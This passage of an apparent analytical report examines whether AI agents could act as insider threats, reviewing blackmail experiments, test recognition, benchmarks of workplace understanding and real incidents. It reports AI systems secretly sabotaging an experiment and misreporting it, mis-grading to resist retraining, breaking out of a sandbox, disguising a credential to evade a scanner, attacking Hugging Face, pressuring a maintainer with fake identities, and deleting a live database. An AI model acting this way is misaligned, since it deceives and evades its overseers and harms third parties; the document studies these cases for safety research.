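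The model did all this in a single session, with no previous time in the organisation. This is evidence that an AI system wouldn't need months among colleagues to learn something it could use against one of them. The speed isn't superhuman, since a human assistant with the same mailbox would probably have reached the same conclusion in a morning.

The experiment was an easy test of learning, though, because there were few decisive facts and the experimenters had planted them. Many real mailboxes would contain no evidence of a private relationship. In one that did, two ambiguous messages about it might be eight months apart among 40,000 invoices, meeting invitations and newsletters. A reader would have to notice them, decide whether they meant what they seemed to mean, and work out whether the man had any say in the matter.

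Blackmail is also a poor way to stay hidden. The person in charge of the shutdown learns from the threat that the AI system is acting against him, and he could forward the threat to the security department. An AI system might therefore learn enough in an afternoon to form a plan and still choose one that exposes it at once.

### Reruns and the problem of test recognition

Newer models have not shown the high rates of 2025 when tested in the same scenarios. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and none took the harmful action in 48 runs. The sample was small, with only three runs for each combination of model, scenario and prompt. A model that blackmails in one run out of five would have about an even chance of completing three runs without doing so. Half of the runs also used a prompt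 that told the model to list everyone affected before deciding, and three of the four models were small and cheap. Some answers to the blackmail scenario reached the length limit before the model announced a decision, although it had rejected the threat in its reasoning up to that point.

Cooper and Velásquez think the most likely explanation is that developers' training now covers the scenarios because they have been public for so long. They conclude that a real test would need harder scenarios that fewer people have seen.

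Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on its agentic misalignment test, meaning that none resorted to blackmail. In one experiment, training a model on good behaviour in situations very similar to the test cut the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding discussion of values and ethics to the training answers cut it to 3 per cent. Anthropic got an equal improvement from quite different material, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. It warns, however, that training close to the test may not carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after such training, but it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5 and later models.

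Another weakness of the perfect scores is that a blackmail rate of zero may mean only that a model behaves well when it recognises a test. Willison quotes Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 4.5, the first model in the series of perfect scores. Anthropic chose not to give full results for these scenarios because the model had often said that it was in a test. The company suspected that the model recognised the test in other runs too, and did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

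Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. Recognising the test therefore seems to account for some of the model's good behaviour, but it still refrained from blackmail about 93 per cent of the time.

Models do not recognise every test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that models rarely showed explicit awareness of being in a simulation, and did so only in a scenario with a complicated flight-booking website.

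Recognising a test is a kind of situated knowledge, because it concerns who is watching and what they are checking. Edward Snowden had similar knowledge when he learned what the NSA's monitoring recorded. A model that can tell a staged mailbox from a real one has worked out something the experimenters tried to hide. But in *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) caution against reading too much into a well-known result showing that models can pick out test transcripts when asked. They argue that this doesn't show that a model knows when it is being tested itself, just as a program that sorts indoor from outdoor photographs needn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

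### Reading a team's history

For their 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios and used an AI system to play the people in them. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, and another model sorted the transcripts by outcome. Three of the scenarios show what a model can learn from an organisation's records.

In the first, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a research project at a fictional AI laboratory. It was told in its instructions that it had been there for two months, but it began each session with only a minimal log and had to reconstruct the rest from the team's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. In one run it found its own earlier objections to a planned experiment, a colleague's unresolved doubts, and the project leader's decision to restrict Gemini's posting and go ahead with the experiment. It reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment, the leader and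 the colleague would notice and probably restart it. It then secretly altered the work so that the experiment had no effect, and reported that all had gone well.

This behaviour is more relevant to the insider argument than blackmail is. The model used a short message history to predict how two particular people would respond to a specific act, and it chose a plan they were less likely to see. But it admitted what it had done when the project leader, in a final check before release, asked whether the run had used the approved settings and whether the report left anything out.

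Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though many stopped or changed the work and told the team. In 12 runs, Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those and in 4 of the other 8. The sample is small, but there is no sign in it that suspecting a test made Gemini behave better.

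In the second scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 was an office assistant in a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was about to exaggerate a safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its attempt to contact outsiders. In its reasoning, it then considered which colleagues might help. One had resigned, another had the documents but had said he couldn't act, and the third, a junior researcher called Jenny, was "scared but possibly willing to act". The model gave Jenny evidence and helped her word a question for researchers at other companies, which she posted.

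That was a sensible assessment of three colleagues, but they had told the model most of it outright. Jenny said that going public would mean losing her job and her career. Real employees may hide their doubts, or mention them only at lunch. The most clear-cut form of the behaviour, in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the organisation, was also uncommon. Lynch and colleagues found it in 3 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.7, in one run each with six other models, and in no runs with another six.

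The third scenario suggests that a model can understand the same files differently from one run to the next. A fictional founder was closing his company, and the files recorded a $35,000 payment to his personal account. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read the record, helped him give an investor an explanation that left out the payment, and later removed the payment from a spreadsheet at his request. It never remarked that it was helping to conceal a fraud. In another run, the same model recognised that the founder's figures would mislead investors and refused to send them. In another, it helped him at first, then warned the investors without telling him.

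### The critics and the experimenters

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The early results caused great excitement, but the psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of his signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of misaligned goals, often repeat the mistakes of that period by relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, leaving theories vague and describing results in language that suits humans better than machines.

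They criticise the blackmail study by name. They point out that its supplementary material acknowledges that the story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The result therefore shows that a model can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often one would do so in a less contrived setting. They compare the model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage is no evidence of how he behaves at home. They also suspect that the result seems alarming largely because the story is menacing. A model told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another was better might also waver between the two, but nobody would consider that dangerous.

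Most of this criticism concerns what models tend to do, which Summerfield and colleagues distinguish from what models can do. The insider argument assumes misalignment, so it depends mainly on ability. Even a model that is only playing a blackmailer has to find the affair in the e-mails. But the criticism also applies to ability, because a model that uses the only useful fact in a story has not shown that it could pick out a useful fact from thousands. The experimenters may have unintentionally drawn attention to that fact, much as Nim's trainers unintentionally prompted his signs.

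Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that a single striking case is enough when the stakes are high, and reply that only repetition can distinguish a real tendency from chance. They accept that a capable model is a risk even if it has no tendency to scheme, but consider this a lesser danger because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. They also concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI models are improving quickly.

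In their follow-up, Lynch and colleagues accept some of the same limits. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models as they went, and they warn against using their rates to rank models. They defend the cases as early warnings that give developers something concrete to measure. In the memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) want governments to treat AI models as insider risks, but they also accept that models may behave differently in use than in such tests.

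One part of the follow-up does have the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Models graded 18 transcripts in which another model refused an instruction, so the correct grade was always "non-compliant". The researchers changed only what they told the models about how the grades would be used. When told that a "non-compliant" grade would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong grade in 74.4 per cent of attempts. When the researchers reversed the stated use, the figure fell to 3.3 per cent, so the stated use must have caused the difference. This is good evidence about how models grade transcripts, but it can't show whether the blackmail results would hold under a similar control.

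### Finding facts and colleagues

Other experiments measure ability without giving the model any reason to misbehave. An early example, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), simulates a small software company with its own code, documents, task lists and chat service. Another language model played the colleagues, each of whom had a name, a role and responsibilities. The 175 tasks covered programming, project management, finance and other office work, and an agent sometimes had to ask the right person for something missing from its instructions. In one finance task, it had to take ambiguous questions to the correct finance director. The best of the twelve models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks.

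More recent tests require a better understanding of the workplace. In *SlackBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents carry out research projects together on Slack. The projects produced about 3,000 messages in 15 channels, with links to code and documents. Humans wrote or substantially rewrote about 70 per cent of the messages. The researchers then asked 140 questions about the archive and allowed up to 20 minutes for each.

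Twenty of the questions were about how colleagues behaved, such as who was leaving work to others or which two people were making arrangements without telling a third. For each one, the researchers edited the whole history to fit the answer. To make Bob a free-rider, they gave his results to other people, added vague messages from him and took him out of technical discussions, and no single message was enough to show that he was free-riding. Another 48 questions had no valid answer, often because they assumed something false, and the model had to explain what was wrong.

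| Model | Questions about colleagues' behaviour | Questions with no valid answer | Average of all four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83% | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73% | 75% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 54% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 21% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 26% | 28% |

These results are better evidence of fast learning than the blackmail experiment is. At ten seconds a message, a person would need more than eight hours just to read the archive, whereas the best models could usually identify the free-rider within 20 minutes. However, the clues were planted, and a real company's archive would be far larger and might contain no clear answer. Twenty questions is also a small sample, and the software around a model affects its score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42 per cent on the questions about colleagues with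 the program used for the table, but 67 per cent with another.

Li and colleagues found that models did better when they could open the exported archive as files than when they had to use Slack's search and listing tools. An employer that provides a complete archive as files may therefore give an AI system more usable knowledge than one that provides the same messages through search tools.

In one of the questions with no valid answer, Li and colleagues asked about the solution to a fault that had never occurred. One OpenAI model began by confirming that the team had solved it, and mentioned only at the end that its answer concerned a different fault. GPT-6 Astra gave answers of this kind to 25 per cent of the questions with no valid answer, and Claude Opus 5.5 to 8 per cent. Such a false belief could ruin a secret plan because, as with the Social Security records, nobody would correct it.

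Some models also make simple mistakes when addressing messages. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes agents that guessed colleagues' e-mail addresses when they could have looked them up. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), a test built around personal apps, a user asked an agent to tell his supervisor that he was ill. The agent had the supervisor's details for one messaging service, but it wrote to an invented recipient on another and then stopped. A new employee might also get an address wrong, but would probably notice that the supervisor hadn't replied.

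The share of failure that comes from missing context seems to depend on how strong the model is. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) simulated an organisation in which nobody told the agent what to do. The agent had to read one employee's mail, chats, calendar and files, work out what work that person owed to others, and do it. In an illustrative task, an engineer has to choose the best of several trained models. The model with the lowest error was trained on more data than the others, but a laboratory rule allows comparisons only between models trained on the same data. The agent has to connect this rule with the training records to choose correctly.

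Across 120 tasks, 17 models scored between 0.23 and 0.70 out of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to find half of the tasks, which accounted for 65 per cent of the credit it lost. Missed tasks accounted for 44 per cent of the credit lost by GPT-5.4-mini and 41 per cent of that lost by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two other weak models. The strongest models lost most of their credit while carrying out tasks they had found, and most often while using business software such as sales or finance systems. Chen and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy in identifying tasks was only weakly related to how well it completed them. As models improve, ignorance of the workplace may explain fewer of their failures, but they could still give themselves away through mistakes in carrying out a plan they understood.

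## What AI agents in real use have understood and missed

An AI agent in a real company works with old code, unfinished projects and colleagues who follow no script. Since 2025, AI companies have published figures on how much of their own work they give to agents, and several incidents have shown what those agents did when things went wrong. The agents often learned a technical system within hours, but they were much worse at keeping track of what people wanted and who had the authority to ask for it. Most of their known failures were discovered within days.

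### How much of the work agents do

Some of the deepest roles are at the companies that build the models. All the figures in this table are the companies' own.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
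| Days of agent work for each day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation | Less than 1 before June 2026 | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 |

The 80 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an article about using AI to develop AI. The later figure comes from the company's stock market listing filing, which Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* summarises. They may not count exactly the same thing, since the first covers code merged into Anthropic's codebase and the second covers contributions to it.

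A model that writes most of a company's code has extensive access but not necessarily much authority. Even saying that a model "leads" the work suggests more autonomy than it has. Eastmoney's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026), a Chinese news item on Anthropic's announcement, reports that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the tasks but was fully autonomous in none of the areas measured. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

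OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of its agents' output. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. (Fortune (2026) instead describes these as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.) Some interventions may have corrected a misunderstanding, while others may have added a detail the researcher had forgotten to mention. The figure doesn't separate the two, but it suggests that somebody was paying attention during much of the longer work.

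METR, an outside organisation, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is much weaker evidence than METR's reading of the data.

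### Learning an unfamiliar system

Anthropic describes a case in which an agent had to acquire situated knowledge quickly. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude worked through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, and found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes. It reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days.

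Claude could not have worked out from general knowledge of computing which option was causing the problem on those machines that day. It found out by experiment, without asking a colleague. This is some of the better evidence for premise 4 of the insider argument, which concerns how well an AI system turns access into knowledge. However, Anthropic selected this example of success. On the most open-ended tasks, the company reports that Claude's success rate was 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude.

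In a second example, from April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of error. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic explains that people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar context in their heads at once. The size of an old codebase is one of the main obstacles for a human newcomer trying to learn it, but it seems to be a smaller obstacle for an agent.

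OpenAI staff similarly say that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research systems. The company reports that researchers now post fewer requests for help on one of the main internal support channels, and that one team has stopped holding its help sessions. The agents can evidently supply some of the local knowledge that researchers used to get from one another.

Asking Claude for help instead of a colleague may make an organisation worse at noticing odd behaviour. An Anthropic employee says work once ran on "a gift economy of small favors", in which each request created a little mutual awareness. Someone who helps a colleague with a script also learns what the colleague is doing, but nobody else learns this if the colleague asks Claude. One of Edward Snowden's fellow administrators asked about his unusually full network drive because they worked on the same systems.

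Anthropic still finds large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. It tested a narrower kind of judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions, each just before a researcher took an unhelpful detour. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice could have been better, these figures show progress between models but don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers.

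Choosing goals matters more to a malicious insider than to a helpful assistant. The engineer whose jobs were crashing told Claude what to fix, but a misaligned AI system with a secret plan would have to decide for itself what was worth doing, and nobody would redirect it when it went wrong.

### The long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why the company paused internal use of a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model was an insider because it had a legitimate role at OpenAI.

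In one evaluation, the model entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then posting the result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

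The model therefore discovered something about its own confinement that OpenAI had apparently missed. Its mistake was much more basic, since a new employee would probably have known that an employer's instruction outranks a contest's. The model may have lost track of the instruction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. If that is the explanation, the model had the relevant information at the start and failed to use it.

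OpenAI noticed the submission and closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen the idea. Six successive record-breaking entries cited the submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

A different task involved private information. The model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions it couldn't see, and tried to recover them from the system that ran the evaluation. A security scanner detected a login credential in the model's first attempt and blocked it. The model then disguised the credential so the scanner wouldn't recognise it.

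OpenAI concluded that such a model can learn the blind spots of an approval system and work around them. Ames and Snowden both relied on this kind of knowledge but kept it to themselves, whereas the model wrote openly, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner. The episode is good evidence that a model can learn what a control fails to catch, but it doesn't show that a model can hide what it has learned.

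After these incidents, OpenAI built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because each step may look acceptable even when the overall result is not. OpenAI then reran the model in some of the environments where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

The cases where the model missed something are revealing because they look ordinary. In one, it noticed that a resource it expected was gone. It explored other machines under its owner's name, then tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, its commands had stopped responding, so it tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it could run. An engineer who shared those machines would have thought about who else was using them, but the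 model seems to have understood what its permissions allowed without understanding what its colleagues would expect.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI discovered a much larger failure on the day it published that account. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report.

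The agents were outsiders to Hugging Face, where they had no role and no permission to enter. They were insiders at OpenAI, where they had an authorised place in an evaluation, and they misused that position too. OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, brought it back with more restrictions, and paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names the attack as one of two developments that made stronger safeguards more urgent.

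OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR judged that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

The agents could use the shared board to learn what their overseers checked, and even an agent with a short session could build on what the others had found. Ames could not have asked hundreds of colleagues to help him work out how the CIA searched for spies, since any of them might have reported him.

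The same cooperation left a very large written record for investigators to read. Attacking another company also brought in people with their own reasons to find out what happened. METR's account doesn't suggest that the agents were trying to remain inside either company for long, so they may not have cared about this.

OpenAI traced the attack to its agents nine days after it began. That is much faster than the almost nine years investigators needed to identify and arrest Ames, but the agents had already finished a week earlier. The victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI did.

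### False identities and a software maintainer

In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported another attempt to influence an outside project. In its runs, an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Maintainers decide which changes go into a shared program. The agent, like an outside contributor, could propose changes but not accept them.

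To try this, the agent had to recognise that one person's decision was blocking it, and that this person might give in if several people seemed to want the change. It could have known both without learning anything about the particular maintainer. The same method appeared in a human case in 2022, when several accounts, which security researchers later suspected were fake, complained to the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression program common on Linux computers, and urged him to accept help. A contributor who used the name Jia Tan took on much of the work and in early 2024 released versions with a hidden way in for attackers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower.

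Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work and earning the maintainer's trust. Pressure from invented users was only a small part of the plan. An agent that can invent such users has shown that it knows the tactic, but a test run is too short to show whether it could also earn trust over years.

### A deleted database

Other agents have failed in less dramatic ways, usually because they misunderstood their job. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose tools write software on request. Lemkin said he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

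The agent was an insider with permission to work on the application. It knew enough to operate the database, but it did not follow the ban on changes and was wrong about how to undo its mistake. It later wrote that it had "panicked", as a person might, but this is poor evidence of what happened inside the model.

Lemkin noticed almost at once because he was using the application himself. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. Restricting the agent's access in this way did not improve its understanding, but it is probably the more reliable remedy for an employer, because the agent can no longer do this particular damage even if it forgets an instruction again.

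### The office shop

Most incidents cover a few hours or days of an agent's work. In Project Vend, a series of trials by Anthropic and the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, a model did the same job for weeks. In spring 2025, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack.

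Claudius could find suppliers of unusual products, but it understood its market badly, and its shop lost money. It offered Anthropic's employees a 25 per cent discount, although they were almost all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would stop giving discounts, then started again within days. It charged $3 for a soft drink that staff could take free from a nearby fridge. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist.

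Some of these mistakes came from missing knowledge, but the discounts did not. A customer had told Claudius what was wrong with them, and it had agreed. A human shopkeeper who had accepted the point would probably have remembered it the following week. Claudius gained much less from time in the job than a person would have, because it didn't reliably keep what it learned.

Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. Claudius now ran on newer models, had better tools for tracking customers, stock and costs, and worked with other agents, one of which acted as chief executive. The shop expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to fixed procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. Such procedures can replace some of the experience that an employee would build up.

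Claudius remained easy to mislead about authority. Staff persuaded it that a vote had made one of them the shop's chief executive. Claudius also offered another employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When *The Wall Street Journal* ran a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters used a forged document to convince the agents that the board had suspended their chief executive's powers, and the agents gave away the stock.

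People learn early in a job who is in charge, and a malicious insider would find it hard to act without knowing this. But the customers in these trials were often trying to trick the shop, and few employees have so many colleagues who lie to them for fun. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Given the best SlackBench results, these trials probably understate how well a current model would understand its office.

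### The cases nobody reports

Records of AI incidents leave out the agents that nobody noticed, just as the collections of human cases leave out undetected insiders. How quickly people noticed the cases above is therefore not evidence of how often agents get caught.

Companies also control much of the evidence about the agents they use internally. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. OpenAI's account of its long-running model is more detailed than most, but OpenAI chose the examples and judged their severity.

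Few known incidents involve an agent hiding an aim for long. The model in the NanoGPT contest was trying to submit a result, the Hugging Face attackers wanted to understand a scorer, and Claudius was trying to run a shop. These cases are useful evidence of what agents can find out at work. They provide little evidence about whether an agent with a secret plan would wait until it had learned enough, and one that did wait would look like any other agent until it acted.

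As people hand more work to agents, they may also find it harder to see what the agents are doing. Business Standard reported that Anthropic's engineers each contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. No engineer can read that much more code as carefully as before. One employee told the company that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

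Anthropic has acknowledged the problem in its stock market filing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, quotes the filing's warning that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work. The version of 10 November also states that Anthropic has met its safety policy's threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. To address such risks, Anthropic plans under the policy to record critical development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders, a term the policy applies to both people and AI systems.

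A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents. As far as anyone knows, those bugs were honest mistakes that nobody had tried to hide.

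## How an AI system's position compares with an employee's

Anthropic and OpenAI have given agents work that employees used to do, but an agent's position differs from an employee's. Premise 3 of the insider argument is that the two roles are alike, and premise 4 is that an AI system can learn from what it has access to at least as well as a person can. An AI system reads far faster than an employee and has wider general knowledge. But it retains less between sessions, and the employer can usually read any notes it keeps.

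Writers on insider risk disagree about how close the comparison is. In their memo for the US government, Pistillo and colleagues call the potential insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Martin and Mercer think some ideas from personnel security are useful for AI despite "profound differences" between AI and humans. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, an article on the national security website Lawfare, Graves (2026) treats trusted AI systems as a counterintelligence problem but says the usual human motives for betrayal don't apply to them.

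The strongest of these claims is based on two similarities between AI models and employees. Both have authorised access, and both are capable of actions that would damage national security. This is a good reason for the government to include AI models in its insider risk programmes, most of which cover only people. It doesn't show that AI models learn about an organisation as employees do, or that the measures used to stop human insiders would also stop AI models.

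### Access and authority

Some AI systems already have access that few new employees would get. Pistillo and colleagues report that the US Department of War runs AI models on classified networks. Its staff can also use a platform, which has had more than 1.3 million users, to create agents that work with its most sensitive unclassified data. The number of users is weak evidence of what any one agent can access, but Martin and Mercer expect AI systems to have more information than human staff on average, because organisations deploy them to process large volumes of it.

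Employees also tend to gain access over time, since nobody cancels their old permissions when they change roles. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI system could also gain access by telling a manager that it needs more to finish its work. But an AI system usually can't handle physical objects. Aldrich Ames carried papers out of the CIA in plastic bags, whereas an AI system has to send a file over a network, where the employer has a chance to log or block it.

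AI systems have much less formal authority than senior employees, but they can still influence decisions. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years the agency would have AI co-workers to help draft its key judgements. Graves compares such a system with Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union for decades. Philby ran the section that worked against Soviet intelligence and later dealt with the Americans in Washington, so he helped shape what Britain and the United States believed about the Soviets. An AI system that summarises reports could also mislead an official by leaving something out, even if it couldn't give orders.

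Premise 3 is therefore fairly strong on access. It is weaker on authority, because Philby's colleagues had promoted him over many years and trusted his judgement, while an official who doubts an AI summary can check it against the original reports. This difference is smaller where people rely on AI summaries without checking them.

### Knowledge brought to the job

Ames, Edward Snowden and Jérôme Kerviel all used knowledge from earlier posts. An AI model also knows a great deal before it starts, but most of that knowledge comes from text that anyone could have read. A new employee is unlikely to have studied even ten of the known insider cases, but Martin and Mercer point out that a model's training data may have included all of them.

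Those cases give a model an incomplete picture of insiders. They describe people who were eventually identified, and officials often remove the details that would be most useful to an imitator, as the House Intelligence Committee did when it blacked out parts of its Snowden review. Training data also contains a lot of fiction. According to Graves, Anthropic explained the blackmail in its 2025 experiment by saying that the model had absorbed stories about machines that resist being switched off. If so, some of what a model has learned could lead it towards a dramatic plan that would fail in a real office.

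An employer can reduce a model's ignorance of the organisation by training it on internal documents. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that developers have fine-tuned a model (trained it further for a particular use) on Department of War data. Without such training, the model resembles a very well-read newcomer. Kerviel had an advantage over such a newcomer because he had worked in the office that checked traders' deals.

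### How long the reading takes

*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a shorter version of Martin and Mercer's argument published by the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that AI insiders will be better than human ones at learning to avoid detection because they can take in more information and are better at finding patterns in it.

To roughly estimate the difference in reading speed between an AI system and an employee, suppose a department has kept 50,000 e-mails averaging 150 words each, or 7.5 million words in all. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. FreeAcademy's *LLM Context Windows Explained* gives a rule of thumb that 1,000 tokens are about 750 words, so the archive contains about 10 million tokens.

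| | Person | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed reading speed | 250 words a minute | 2,000 tokens a second |
| Time to read the archive once | 500 hours | 83 minutes |
| In 40-hour working weeks | 12.5 | 0.03 |

Both speeds are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them, since a model ten times slower would still finish in 14 hours. *Large Context Window AI Models*, a list on the price comparison site LMMarketCap, gives a price of $10 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT Astra, so the whole archive would cost only about $100.

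The model could not, however, consider the whole archive at once, because its context window limits how much text it can take into account at one time. *Context window and pricing comparison*, with entries dated September 2026, lists windows of 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,048,576 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1,000,000 for Claude Fable 5.1, while LMMarketCap gives 1.1 million for GPT Astra. At that size, a model would have to read the archive in about ten batches and take notes. If an e-mail in the second batch explained a strange payment in the ninth, the model could connect them only if it had noted the relevant detail or went back to look.

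Models also use long texts unevenly. *Why Claude's new 1M context length is a big deal* describes "context rot", in which a model begins to lose or confuse details as a session gets longer. This has become less of a problem. Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 scores 78.3% on MRCR v2* reports that earlier versions scored around 18.5 per cent on the same test, which involves finding specific facts hidden among a million tokens. But the test supplies the question, while an insider reading an archive has to notice which ordinary-looking facts matter without being asked about them.

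Agents rarely read everything they can access. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's records and gave agents the view that a particular employee would have had. Agents in each position could see hundreds of files, and those in two positions could see 775. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol opened files and records about 29 times per run on average, including repeats. They read the evidence they needed for 72.8 per cent of the points on which the experimenters scored them.

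Industry experts then chose a small set of files for each task, typically about nine. Given these files, the agents reached the evidence 90.4 per cent of the time, and the share of points they passed rose from 68.0 to 76.7 per cent. When they found the evidence, they did about equally well with or without the experts' selection. Hua and Lian's agents mainly had trouble knowing where to look, which an experienced employee often knows already.

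An AI agent's reading speed still makes premise 4 more plausible, particularly for facts that are written down, because an agent that looks in the wrong place can try again much faster than a person can.

### What a model keeps

A person who spent 500 hours reading a department's e-mails would forget most of the wording but would get to know the department. An AI model's lasting knowledge is in its parameters, the numerical values that developers set by training it. An ordinary working session doesn't change these values, so the model itself retains nothing from the session after it ends.

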